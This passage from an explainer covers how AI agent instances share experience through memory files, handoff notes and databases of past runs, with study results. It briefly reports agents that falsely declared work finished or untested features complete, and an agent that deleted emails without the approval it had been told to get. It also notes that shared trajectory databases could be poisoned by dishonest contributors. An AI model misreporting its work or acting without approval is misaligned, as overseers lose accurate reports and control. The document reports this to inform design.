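# Shared memory stores and skill libraries as knowledge transfer among AI agent instances

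## What it means for AI instances to share experience

Shared memory stores and skill libraries are collections of text and code that AI agents write as they work and that other agents read later. An AI agent is a language model running inside a program that lets it take actions, such as searching files, running commands and opening web pages, and choose its next action based on the results. Training sets the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it responds to any input. A shared store passes one agent's findings to another as text or code, without changing these weights.

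Much of the interest in these stores comes from the claim that identical copies of a model can learn different things separately and then share all of it almost at once. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has argued this since 2023. Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, quotes the popular form of the claim, from a May 2023 conference talk: "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it." Hinton added that people can't do this, and that teaching someone else quantum mechanics is long and painful. Some arguments about AI takeover start from this advantage. It is less clear that today's agents have it, because they mostly don't use the mechanism Hinton describes.

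### Hinton's mechanism: averaging weight changes

The abstract of Hinton's lecture *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* describes thousands of identical agents that look at thousands of different datasets and share the results "by averaging their weight changes". This is ordinary practice in training large models.

Take N copies of a model, all with the same weights w, and give each copy a different batch of data. Copy number i computes a gradient, gᵢ, which is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry gives the direction and the rate at which the copy's error would change if that weight rose slightly. The copies exchange their lists, take the average, and all make the same adjustment:

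w(new) = w − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Afterwards all the copies are identical again, and each has changed in response to data it did not process. If the batches are equal in size, the averaged gradient is exactly what a single copy would have computed on all the data pooled together, so the exchange loses nothing. This equivalence weakens if the copies train alone for many steps before averaging, because their weights diverge. Buntz (2024), in *The Godfather of AI weighs in on engineering controls for superintelligent AI*, reports an analogy Hinton likes to use, in which everyone in a lecture hall takes a course in a different subject, the audience averages its gradients, and everyone then knows what everyone learned.

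Hinton told the interviewer Alex Kantrowitz (in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*) that copies of a model with a trillion connections would exchange something like a trillion bits. A 100-word note, at six characters a word and eight bits a character, holds about 5,000 bits, or 200 million times fewer. That ratio probably exaggerates the gap in useful knowledge, because the next agent often needs only a single sentence, and most of a trillion-bit update has no bearing on its task. The ratio is a fairer measure for knowledge that is hard to put into a sentence, such as a feel for which of two designs will cause trouble later.

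Averaging weights requires two things. The copies must be identical, since averaging the five-thousandth weight of two models makes sense only if that weight has the same function in both. The weights must also be free to change during learning. GPT-4 and Gemini, the examples in Hinton's abstract, met both conditions during training. An agent working for a customer usually doesn't meet the second, because its weights are fixed.

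### Why a new instance starts with nothing

An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own conversation or task and no access to other copies' work unless a person or program supplies it. A company may run thousands of instances of one model at once. Everything specific to an instance's task is in its context window, the limited amount of text the model can take into account at one time: the instructions, the files it has opened, and the output of the commands it has run. The session does not change the model's weights.

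Hinton himself regards this as a gap. In a fireside chat written up by Workday, a business-software company, he said that current models lack "fast weights", connections that change quickly and so hold recent history. Standard systems keep their weights fixed while they process a sequence. Other researchers are trying to remove this limit. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* introduces Oak Lab, which Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, founded with Javed, his former student, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

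Suppose an agent is fixing bugs in a company's billing software. The tests keep failing, and after forty minutes the agent discovers that a ledger database has to be running before they start. The full record of what the agent saw, what it did and how the run ended is called its trajectory. A second instance of the same model, which starts work on the same software a minute later, has the same weights but an empty context window, so it will also spend forty minutes discovering that the database has to be running.

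An operator can pass on everything in an agent's memory by copying it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on machine intelligence beyond the human level, lists lossless replication of a system's code and memory state among the advantages of digital systems. For a language-model agent, that means starting a hundred new instances from the first agent's context window, so that all hundred have the ledger discovery and everything else in it. But copying only transfers experience from one instance to many, and only at the moment of the copy. After that, the hundred instances accumulate different experiences, and no operation on context windows corresponds to averaging. The best an operator can do is join the texts end to end, and they soon become too long for a context window. If 1,000 instances each produce a trajectory of 50,000 words in a day,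 the total is 50 million words, far more than even a million-word context window could hold, so something has to select and shorten the material.

Genewein and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of sharing. Any digital system can store its inputs and outputs and let others replay them, for instance as material for later training. Collectives of homogeneous instances can also share averaged gradients. They caution that replaying stored experience has limits, because observing someone else's decisions can be causally insufficient for learning to make good ones. In the billing example, the trajectory might show that the agent started the database, waited two minutes, and then saw the tests pass. A reader of that record can't tell whether the database or the wait made the difference, whereas the original agent could have tried again without the wait.

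### The channels that deployed agents use

Four kinds of written channel now let AI instances share experience, as averaging does in training. "Memory store" is the general term for a collection of text or code that outlasts a session and that later instances can read.

The simplest is the memory file, a text file of instructions or notes that an agent loads when it starts work. The Agentic AI Foundation's overview *Agent memory* gives two common examples. AGENTS.md holds build commands, tests and conventions for a software project, and CLAUDE.md holds the standing instructions that people write for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code can also write its own notes about corrections and patterns it encounters. In the billing example, the file would gain one line telling the agent to start the ledger database before running the tests.

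A handoff note has a narrower purpose. One instance writes it to tell the instance that continues the same job what has been done and what to do next. For example, it might write that three of five bugs are fixed and that the fourth seems to be in the currency conversion.

Retrieval databases hold collections too large to load in full. Their entries may be complete trajectories or lessons, which are short rules or summaries that a model writes from one or more trajectories. Retrieval searches the database, selects a few entries, and places them in the agent's context window.

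A skill library contains procedures, each written as instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task requires them. The ledger discovery could become a script that starts every service in the right order, and later instances could run it without learning why the order matters.

Some of what vendors sell as agent memory does not belong on this list. AAIF points out that developers also use "memory" for saved conversations and for checkpoints, which let an interrupted workflow resume where it stopped. A checkpoint preserves experience only for the run that produced it. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, keeps the checkpoints of a single thread of work separate from the stores that several threads can read.

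Unlike averaged weights, text files let people inspect, correct and delete individual lines, and they can carry a lesson between different companies' models, even when the models' weights have nothing in common. These advantages last only as long as agents write in a language that people read. In a November 2026 television interview, which appears in Chinese in 观察者网's *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026), Hinton said that agents still communicate with each other mostly in English but that this is changing fast.

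### Record, store, find, apply

For the ledger discovery to help a later instance, four things have to go right.

- Record: the agent, or a separate program that reads its trajectory, has to recognise the discovery as worth keeping and write it down accurately.
- Store: the entry has to survive, in a place that the later instance has permission to read. A summary that drops the detail ends the matter here.
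- Find: the entry has to be in the later instance's context window at the moment when it is relevant.
- Apply: the later instance has to see that the entry fits its situation, and act on it correctly.

Most of this has no counterpart in weight averaging. Averaging changes the weights that process every later input, so no one has to decide what is worth recording or search for it later.

Losses along such a chain compound. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four steps succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others. Then about 41% of what the first instance learned reaches the next task (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41). Perfecting one step, for example with a search that never misses, raises the total only to 51%. For 80% to reach the next task, each step would need to succeed about 95% of the time.

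The result depends heavily on the strong assumption that the steps fail independently. If every step loses the same fifth of lessons, 80% get through, but only 20% do if each step loses a different fifth. Some positive correlation seems likely, since a discovery that is hard to put into words will also be hard to search for. Having more instances also helps. When two instances make the same discovery and each has an 80% chance of recording it, the chance that at least one does so is 96%. However, the store then holds more near-duplicates, which make the right entry harder to find.

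The calculation also treats every failure as a mere absence. It has no term for the lesson that arrives safely and is wrong.

### Five tests for "instantly shared experience"

The claim that "all the others know it" covers several properties. A store may do well on speed and badly on correctness, so it helps to assess each property separately.

Speed is the time between one instance discovering something and another being able to use it. Genewein and colleagues note that current language models can take in several books in seconds, so reading adds little delay. Delays arise because many agents write their notes only at the end of a session, and because an agent that loaded a memory file an hour ago won't see lines added since unless something prompts it to look again.

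Completeness is the share of a trajectory's useful content that reaches the receiving instance. It can be tested by comparing an instance that has the whole original trajectory in its context window with one that has only the written lesson. If only the first solves a follow-up task, the lesson left something out.

Measuring correctness also requires a no-memory baseline, which is the same agent's score on the same tasks with nothing from a memory store. A higher average score can hide regressions, which are tasks the agent solves without memory but fails with it. For example, if an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks without memory and 66 with it, the gain of six might consist of ten new successes and four regressions. An entry can also become wrong between the time one agent writes it and another reads it, so, as AAIF points out, a system can retrieve exactly what it stored and still act on outdated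 information.

Shared text usually reaches only some of a model's instances. A handoff note reaches one successor, a project's memory file reaches the agents on that project, and an organization's store reaches at most that organization, while the same model may be running for thousands of other customers. These limits are often deliberate. The billing company does not want its database layout in a competitor's context window, and even within one firm some agents should not read what others have written. Averaging in training has no such boundaries between copies. Unlike averaging, however, text can also reach agents that run on a different model.

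The resources needed to read shared notes are easy to overlook because storing text takes almost none. Using knowledge that training has put in the weights adds no text to the input, whereas each time an agent loads a stored note, it uses computation and takes up space that the task could have used. Let w be the resources spent writing and maintaining an entry, n the number of later sessions that load it, r the resources used to read it once, p the chance that it is relevant to a given session, and s the resources it saves when it is. The entry saves more than it uses when p × s is greater than r + w/n. The line about the ledger database easily meets this condition if every agent on the billing software has to run the tests. If the same line is in a file that loads for every agent in the company, and only one in 5,000 ever works on billing, p × s falls to about half a second of saved work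 per session.

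## Memory files and handoff notes

The simplest way to pass on the ledger discovery is to put a line in a memory file. Nobody has to search for it later, because the program that runs the agent loads the whole file at the start of every session, whatever the task.

### How an agent loads and edits its memory files

Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes the two kinds of memory file that Claude Code had in June 2026. People write the first kind, CLAUDE.md, though the /init command has the agent look through the code and draft a first version. The agent writes the second kind, called "auto memory", to record build commands, debugging insights and users' preferences. It doesn't save something every session, only when it expects the information to be useful in a future one.

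When a session starts, Claude Code looks for CLAUDE.md in the folder where the user launched it and in every folder above that one. It joins the files end to end, broadest in scope first, and puts the text into the context window. It loads files in subfolders only when the agent opens something there. It also loads the start of MEMORY.md, the index for auto memory, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first. The agent opens the more detailed memory files as needed. AGENTS.md serves the same purpose as CLAUDE.md for OpenAI's Codex and many other coding agents. Claude Code doesn't read AGENTS.md directly, but a team that uses several agents can import it into CLAUDE.md with one line.

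A 640-word file takes up less than half a percent of a 200,000-token context window (a token is a word fragment, about three-quarters of an English word), but everything else in the window also affects what the model does. Anthropic recommends staying under 200 lines because Claude follows longer files less reliably, and warns that if two rules conflict, Claude may pick one arbitrarily. The file reaches the model as an ordinary message and isn't enforced, so a company that wants to rule out a command has to block it in the program's settings.

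The agent edits these files with the same tools it uses on code, so it can add, reword or delete lines. If a user tells it to remember that the tests need a local database, it saves that to auto memory. To change CLAUDE.md, the user has to ask for that specifically or edit the file by hand. Developers who build their own agents can get similar behavior from Anthropic's Memory tool, which lets Claude create, read, update and delete files in a directory that persists between sessions.

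Which instances can read the ledger line depends on the file it is saved in. Every copy of the project on one machine shares the same auto memory, but other machines and cloud sessions don't. CLAUDE.md is stored with the code, so the whole team gets the line once someone saves the change to the shared project and the others download it. By default, an instance's notes to itself go into auto memory, and a person has to move them to CLAUDE.md to share them beyond that machine.

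### What the files do to success rates and costs

More than 60,000 public code repositories contain a memory file, mostly because vendors recommend them. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), a study from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar, tested whether these files help agents solve tasks.

The researchers used two benchmarks. SWE-bench Lite is a standard set of 300 tasks from 11 popular Python projects. In each task, the agent reads a problem report and changes the code, and hidden tests determine whether it succeeded. None of these projects had memory files, so the researchers had each agent generate one with its vendor's recommended command. The second benchmark, CTXBench, was new and had 138 tasks from 12 less well-known projects whose developers had already written memory files, averaging 641 words. There the researchers could compare agents given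 no file, a model-written file or the developers' own file. Less well-known projects also make a fairer test, because a model may have learned a lot about the popular ones in training.

Across four combinations of agent and model, model-written files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on SWE-bench Lite and 2% on CTXBench. Developer-written files raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes is statistically significant. Developer-written files did beat model-written ones (p = 0.038, meaning a gap this large would occur about 4% of the time if the two kinds worked equally well), but this was one of four comparisons, and a standard correction for that would raise the figure to about 15%. The increase in cost is much clearer. Model-written files raised the cost of running the model by 20% and 23% on the two benchmarks, and developer-written files raised it by up to 19%. On CTXBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5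 went from 41 steps and $1.15 per task without a file to 47 steps and $1.33 with a model-written one.

The agents did use the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Agents with a file also ran more tests, searched more and read more, which accounts for much of the extra cost. These habits may be good, but they rarely turned a failure into a success.

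The overviews of the project's layout had no such effect. Gloaguen and colleagues counted the steps an agent took before it first touched a file that the real fix had changed, and found that an overview in the context window did not meaningfully reduce them. One model, GPT-5.1 mini, took longer because it ran commands to find the memory file and reread it, although the text was already in its context window. The overviews probably didn't help because they duplicate what an agent can learn in a few steps by listing folders and searching for a function name. They are also too general to point to the file with a particular bug.

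Hidden tests don't measure everything a memory file is for. If the maintainers want every function documented in a certain style, an agent that complies does better work than one that doesn't but gets the same score. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend using the files for such requirements and leaving out what the project's documentation already covers.

The model-written half of the study is weak evidence about sharing experience for a different reason. The agents generated those files from the code before attempting any task, so the files held no lessons from experience and nothing the next instance couldn't have read for itself. Developers' files do contain some lessons from experience, mixed in with overviews and style rules, which may be why they did somewhat better.

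*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, July 2026) reports a smaller experiment with newer models, using Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5. Each agent attempted real tasks from three Python projects, with three repeats, under three conditions: no memory file, the full AGENTS.md in its instructions, or a set of topic files that it could choose to open. Claude Code passed 53% of its runs with no memory file, 56% with the full file and 56% with the topic files. The corresponding figures for Codex were 59%, 57% and 53%.

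Khatri then read the near misses, where an agent failed between one and four tests. In one, the agent was supposed to refresh a login token before it expired, but wrote code that retried after a failure. In another, the agent built an entire optimization but introduced a bug. The agents had the facts they needed but made errors of design or precision, which a memory file about the project is unlikely to fix.

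A project called opshin may be an exception. Its AGENTS.md includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Without the warning, Claude ran the full suite an average of 3.7 times per run. With AGENTS.md in its instructions, it did so 2.4 times, and with the topic files 1.7 times, and it finished about 24% sooner. Like the ledger line, the warning records a fact that someone found out by waiting and that an agent can't see by reading the code. But the evidence comes from five tasks, Khatri found the effect only after looking for explanations, and Codex showed nothing similar.

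The small sample also limits the main result. Codex attempted 17 tasks and Claude 15, and on most of them an agent either passed every time or failed every time, whatever it had read. Khatri's simulation suggests that an experiment of this size would detect a true difference of 30 percentage points only 57% of the time, and that it would take 120 to 200 tasks to reliably detect a 10-point difference. So the experiment can't rule out a moderate benefit, but together with the larger ETH Zurich study, it makes a big one look unlikely for ordinary files on ordinary Python tasks.

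### Handoff notes in long jobs

A job that outlasts a context window can continue in two ways, both of which rely on a short text to represent hours of work. In compaction, the program replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary, and the same session continues. In a reset, the program clears the context and starts a new instance, which has only the notes and files that its predecessor left.

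Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares agents on a long project to engineers who work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous shift. A harness is the program that runs the model's commands and manages its context window. Anthropic's engineers used one agent to set up a software project and a series of coding agents to build it. The first agent left the others a script for starting the application, a progress log, and a list of more than 200 features the finished product should have.

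Each item guards against an earlier failure. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* describes agents that tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, leaving broken code with no explanation. Later instances saw how much already existed and declared the project finished. A list with 150 features still open makes that mistake harder to make. Agents also marked features as complete without testing them end to end, and no handoff note can correct that, because the note would contain the predecessor's mistaken belief.

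The best form of handoff depends on the model. In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached its perceived context limit. Compaction didn't fix this, so the engineers relied on context resets. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly stopped doing this, and the engineers went back to one continuous session with automatic compaction. That removed the separate handoff note, but the summaries still had to preserve the information needed to continue the work.

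### Sixteen agents building a compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes a much larger test of notes between instances. Carlini had 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

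Every session began in a fresh environment with an empty context window. Four kinds of text connected one session to the next:

- README and progress files, which Carlini told the agents to update often, held the current status.
- Lock files told the others that a task was taken. An agent claimed a job by creating a file such as parse_if_statement.txt in a shared folder, and deleted the file when it had finished.
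- Agents stuck on a bug often kept a running list of the approaches that had failed and the work that remained.
- Git, the system that stored the code, kept a history of every change that an agent submitted.

This worked well while the job consisted of hundreds of separate failing tests, because each agent could pick a different one. It stopped working when the agents had to compile the Linux kernel, which is a single enormous test. They all hit the same bug, each fixed it, and they overwrote one another's fixes. Although the agents shared a store and had identical weights, they kept relearning the same thing, because an agent in the middle of a task doesn't see what the others have found until it fetches their changes. Better notes would not have helped much. Carlini solved the problem by dividing the work differently. GCC, an established compiler, handled most of the kernel's files, chosen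 at random, and Claude's compiler handled the rest, so each agent ran into different bugs.

Other losses were more gradual. Agents often rewrote functions that already existed elsewhere in the code, so Carlini assigned one agent to merge the duplicates. Late in the project, new features frequently broke old ones, so he added a system that ran the tests on each change and blocked any that broke existing code. Tests like these also pass on knowledge. When an agent fixes a bug and leaves a test for it, the test fails if a later agent reintroduces the bug, even if that agent has read nothing beforehand or doesn't recognize that a lesson applies. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, which suggests that the notes alone would not have been enough. However, he didn't run a version without notes, so nobody knows how much they contributed.

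### What a handoff loses

Suppose an instance fixing the billing software leaves this note, invented here for illustration:

> Bugs 1–3 of 5 are fixed and committed, and the tests pass. Bug 4 puts totals off by a cent on some euro invoices, probably because of rounding in the currency conversion. I tried rounding once at the end instead of on every line, but that didn't help, so I reverted it. Start the ledger database before running tests. Don't touch the tax module. Fix bug 4 next, then bug 5.

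It's a decent note. The successor can look up the first three fixes in the commit history, and it won't lose forty minutes to the database. But the writer had seen a list of eleven wrong invoices, all of which included a discount. It didn't notice the pattern, so it wrote "some". The attempt that "didn't help" may have corrected nine of the eleven, but the writer never committed it, so it isn't in the history. The successor also can't tell whether the warning about the tax module came from the user or from the writer's own caution, or whether it still applies after Thursday's release. It could recover the list of invoices by rerunning the tests, but it has no way to recover the conversation with the user.

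KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured what such notes save. They interrupted a coding agent on 75 tasks at fixed moments, such as just after its first edit or first test result, which produced 181 unfinished jobs. A successor took over each job under four conditions: with the code alone, or with the code plus either the complete log of the predecessor's actions, a free-form summary, or a structured note with fields such as changed files, test evidence and remaining uncertainty. The results for two of the three successor models follow, where an event is one action by the agent or one result from a tool.

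| What the successor received | Qwen: solved | Qwen: median events | Devstral: solved | Devstral: median events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 46.4% | 99 | 34.3% | 175 |
| Full log | 52.5% | 41 | 49.2% | 73 |
| Free-form summary | 51.4% | 53 | 43.6% | 123 |
| Structured note | 50.8% | 55 | 44.8% | 125 |

Notes reliably saved work. They had a smaller effect on whether the successor solved the task, and this effect was not statistically significant for Qwen or for Gemma, the third model. The full log did best on both measures for all three models, but it made the first prompt about nine times as long as a note did. Structured fields had no clear advantage over free prose. In the billing example, a field for test evidence might have preserved the result of the failed attempt, but no field would have captured the discounts, because the writer didn't know that they mattered.

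These percentages include 61 jobs, out of 181, that the predecessor had already solved when the researchers interrupted it, so the successor only had to avoid breaking anything. Of the 110 jobs that still needed finishing, each successor solved between 24% and 28% in its best condition. All three models are small by current standards, with 24 to 31 billion weights.

A successor can also have the right information and fail to act on it. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 739 synthetic jobs, each with 8 to 17 requirements for the successor to meet. For example, if the first agent has already changed a customer's delivery address, the second should report the change and not make it again. Six models took over with the most recent part of the transcript, a structured note of the same length, or the full history. GPT-5.4, the best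 of the six, met every requirement in 45% of jobs with the recent transcript, 52% with the note and 58% with the full history. For this model, the note therefore closed about half the gap between the recent transcript and the full history. But even with the full history, GPT-5.4 missed at least one requirement in 42% of jobs, and better notes can't reduce that number.

Standing instructions seem especially easy to lose, because a summary of progress can look complete without them. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives the example of an agent that had to ask before deleting emails. After a compaction the user told it to continue, and it deleted ten without approval. The paper also found that at most 28.6% of instructions that occurred naturally in coding sessions survived into the summary. Repeated compaction loses more. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) looked at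 long programming tasks with three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. On average, the first summary was missing about one of the three rules, and the tenth about two. A memory file helps preserve such rules, a benefit that the studies of success rates didn't test. After a compaction, Claude Code rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk, so a rule in that file comes back in full, whereas a rule that the user gave only in conversation may not.

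The most precise measurement of what handoffs lose comes from Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*. Liu built 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one, lamps show how to set two dials, one button starts a timed operation, and another completes it only if the dials match and the player has made a further move first. An agent that knows nothing almost never wins, and an agent with a 300-character statement of the rules nearly always does. So the knowledge fits in a short note, and any failure to pass it on must have another cause. Agents played eight rounds of each game, with a new starting position every time, and scored up to five marks per round. Liu compared four arrangements:

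- M: one agent plays all eight rounds and keeps its whole history.
- F: a new agent plays each round, after reading the full record of all earlier rounds.
- C: a new agent plays each round from a 300-character note, and the writer of the note can read the full record.
- R: a new agent plays each round from a 300-character note, and the writer has seen only the previous note and its own round.

R is the usual chain of handoffs. All six models that Liu tested learned less in R than in M, and lost between 19% and 48% of what the single agent had gained from experience. After eight rounds, the chain had reached the level of a single agent after roughly four rounds for four of the models, and after two and a half to three for the others. The total loss splits exactly into three parts:

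M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)

On the ten games where GPT-6.1 Sol lost the most marks, its average loss over the last four rounds was 2.59 marks. Replacing the agent accounted for almost none of this (−0.05). Compressing the full record once into 300 characters accounted for 0.82 marks, and writing each note from the previous note instead of the record accounted for another 1.82, or 70% of the total.

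Replacing the agent caused no loss, which supports the idea that copies can share what they learn. Genewein and colleagues cautioned that a record of someone else's decisions may not be enough to learn from. In these games it was enough, although each new agent also had a round of its own to try out what it had read. The loss occurs when agents write the notes. If a rule takes several rounds to work out, no single writer has enough of the scattered observations to see it, and those that seem unimportant are left out of the note. The eleven discounted invoices are an example. Liu found almost no loss (0.03 marks) in games that GPT-6.1 Sol could work out within two rounds, and a loss of about one mark in those that took it more than four or that it never solved. The ledger discovery belongs with the easy games, since an agent can make it in one session and pass it on in a sentence.

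Telling the writer to record its evidence, revise the old note, or keep a list of open questions made little difference, but allowing longer notes helped. Raising the limit from 300 to 1,500 characters increased GPT-6.1 Sol's score in the ordinary chain from 1.65 to 3.83, probably because a longer note has room for observations that nobody has explained yet.

Liu advises keeping the raw record and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends the same design because, without the raw record, an agent that overwrites a note permanently loses whatever the new version leaves out. But a round in Liu's games lasts at most 60 moves, so a writer can easily read the whole record. The agents on Carlini's compiler wrote 140 million tokens, enough to fill a million-token context window 140 times, so whoever wrote the last note could have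 read only a small part of the record.

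## Shared databases of past runs

When the record of earlier work is too long to read, an agent has to search it. Kim, He and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*, built a shared database of trajectories for several dozen models and measured how much it helped them. (Transactive memory is psychologists' term for how members of a group keep track of who knows what.)

### How a run becomes searchable

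A trajectory in this system is a sequence of steps, each of which pairs what the agent observed with the action it took. For every step t of a successful run, the database stores an entry with a key, which the search compares, and a value, which the searching agent gets to read:

key(t) = f(task description, the five steps before t, the observation at t)

value(t) = steps t to t + 4

Here f is an embedding model, which converts text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. When an agent searches, the program applies f to that agent's task, last five steps and current observation, and looks for the closest stored keys. The agent receives a five-step chunk that begins with the action another agent took in a similar position. The chunks overlap, so a run of 20 steps produces 20 entries.

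In the billing example, the useful entry would have a key containing the failed tests and a value that starts with the command to launch the ledger database. Another instance whose tests fail in the same way could retrieve this entry. But the first instance saw those failures many times during its forty minutes, and every time except the last, it then tried something useless. Because the run eventually succeeded, the database also holds those useless steps, and their keys match just as well.

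Similarity alone can't separate the good entries from the useless ones, so Kim and colleagues also trained rerankers, small models that reorder the search results by how much they are likely to help. The training target is marginal utility:

marginal utility of a chunk = score with the chunk − score without it

To measure how much a chunk helps, the researchers have an agent attempt a training task without help. They pick a random point in that run and restart the agent from there five times, each time with a different chunk from the top 20 search results. They label a chunk 1 if it turns a failure into a success, −1 if it turns a success into a failure, and 0 if the result stays the same. These labels are noisy because each one compares only two runs, and an agent may do better on a second try by luck.

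The reranker predicts marginal utility from 44 features, including the overlap between the two agents' situations and the benchmark scores of the model that produced the run. It passes only the highest-ranked chunk to the agent. At every step, a planner, run as a separate model call, determines whether the current chunk still fits or the agent should search again.

### What other agents' runs added

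Kim and colleagues used two benchmarks. ALFWorld simulates a household in text, where the agent must find objects and then clean, heat, cool or place them. WebArena consists of working copies of websites, such as a shop, a forum and a map. The 34 models that searched the database ranged from a Llama model with 3 billion weights to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers divided the test tasks among the models, repeated this five times with different assignments, and averaged the results.

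| What the agent received | ALFWorld: solved | ALFWorld: steps | WebArena: solved | WebArena: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 47.1% | 11.8 | 18.2% | 22.0 |
| Most similar chunk | 55.1% | 11.2 | 20.5% | 20.3 |
| Choice of the best reranker | 64.3% | 10.3 | 20.5% | 19.9 |

The gain is large in ALFWorld but only two tasks out of 88 in WebArena, where one of the three rerankers did not achieve even that. Kim and colleagues suggest that WebArena's tasks are longer and that early mistakes do more damage there. The WebArena rerankers were also trained on only 290 labeled examples, compared with 3,550 for ALFWorld.

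The database normally contained no runs of the test tasks. In a separate experiment with one small model, GPT-OSS 20B, the researchers added such runs. The agent's success rate in ALFWorld was 20% without memory, 34% with the normal database and 39% with the added runs. In WebArena the figures were 17%, 20% and 40%. So the agent failed about 60% of the tasks even when the database could contain their solutions. The experiment doesn't show why. Perhaps no agent had solved some of these tasks, and in other cases the search may have missed the right chunk or the agent may have misused it.

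Retrieval reduced the number of tokens used per solved task. For GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3-32B, the number fell by 34% and 28% in ALFWorld, and by 34% and 11% in WebArena. Most of this reduction came from solving more tasks, since the added chunk made the total input longer in three of the four cases. The count covers only the calls in which a model chooses an action and omits the planner, which runs at every step, so the true reduction is smaller.

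Chunks from one kind of task also helped with others. In ALFWorld, agents solved 60% of tasks when they could retrieve only from other task types, 63% when they could retrieve only from the same type, and 65% with no restriction. Heating a potato and cleaning one have most of their steps in common, so some transfer is to be expected. In WebArena, where the task types are much narrower, the corresponding figures were 19%, 28% and 30%, on only 47 tasks.

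The most encouraging result for the idea of AI copies pooling what they know is that a model's gain from another model's chunks was almost unrelated to how much stronger or weaker the other model was on general benchmarks. Kim and colleagues measured this gain for each pair of models by comparing the searching model's success rate when it received a chunk from the other model with its success rate without memory. The correlations were between 0.03 and 0.09, none statistically significant. One likely reason is that the database admits only successes, and a weak model's successful way of heating a potato is about as good as a strong model's. But each pair had few tasks in common, and the resulting noise pushes correlations toward zero, so the data could hide a moderate effect. Still, gains did transfer between different models, whether the contributor was weaker or stronger, which isn't possible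 with averaged weights. In ALFWorld, though, only 51% of pairs showed a gain with plain search, and 61% with the best reranker.

A larger database also helped. ALFWorld success rose steadily as the researchers increased the database from a tenth of its size to the whole. In WebArena, success dipped at half size and was highest at full size. Kim and colleagues suspect that a medium-sized database has enough plausible entries to mislead agents and too few good ones. With 88 tasks, the dip could also be chance. Most of the ALFWorld database was ready-made. Three producers supplied 98.6% of it, mostly from a small model trained for that benchmark. The other 31 producers supplied 1.4% of the entries but 32% of the chunks that agents retrieved, which suggests that variety mattered more than quantity.

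The design has two large gaps. It stores only successful runs, so an agent can't learn from the database that an approach doesn't work. And Kim and colleagues assume that every contributor is honest, although anyone who can add runs to such a database can choose actions that other people's agents will see. The design also requires knowing which runs succeeded. A benchmark has a scorer for this, but an agent fixing a company's billing software usually doesn't.

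### Transfer between different agent systems

Different models can share raw steps if they all use the same interface. Sharing is harder between agent systems with different tools and instructions, because steps that call a tool are of little use to an agent without it. *Agent KB* (Tang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by having a model rewrite logs into a common format that keeps the problem, the plan and the lessons but drops system-specific details. Its database for general questions drew on about 7,500 tasks from four collections.

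The researchers tested Agent KB on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that call for web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. GPT-4.1 answered 91 correctly (55%) without the database and 101 (61%) with it. However, the baseline agent had only one attempt at each question, while the agent with Agent KB made an attempt, got advice from two helper agents that had searched the database, and then tried again. When the researchers removed the search and kept the rest, the agent answered 95 correctly, so stored experience accounts for about six of the ten extra answers. With raw logs in the database instead of the rewritten entries, it answered 96, one more than with no search. Overall, the full system corrected 25 of the baseline's wrong answers but got 15 questions wrong that the baseline had answered correctly.

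*XferAgent* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a private store and connects them all to a shared one. After every run, including failed ones, a model writes an entry that describes either a strategy that worked or a mistake to avoid. The program removes the original task, the answer and the full trajectory before copying the entry to the shared store. If the shared store already has an entry of the same type with nearly the same meaning, the program merges the two. When several existing entries match about equally well, it adds the new entry separately to avoid merging the wrong pair.

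XferAgent also keeps track of how agents fared when they had an entry in their context window. It rates each entry from the results of all agents except the one now searching:

rating = (successes + κ × u₀) / (uses + κ)

In the ALFWorld experiment u₀ was 0.5 and κ was 2, so an unused entry starts at 0.5. If other agents have used it three times and succeeded each time, its rating rises to (3 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 0.8. The searching agent replaces u₀ with 0.8 and adds its own results. If it has used the entry twice and failed both times, the rating becomes (0 + 2 × 0.8) / (2 + 2) = 0.4. Other agents' experience thus serves as a first guess that the agent's own experience gradually overrides, which is a sensible way to treat advice from a system that works differently. But unlike marginal utility, this rating doesn't subtract what the agent would have scored without the entry, so an entry that happens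 to come up on easy tasks will get a high rating even if it does nothing.

The success rates in four experiments were as follows, in percent.

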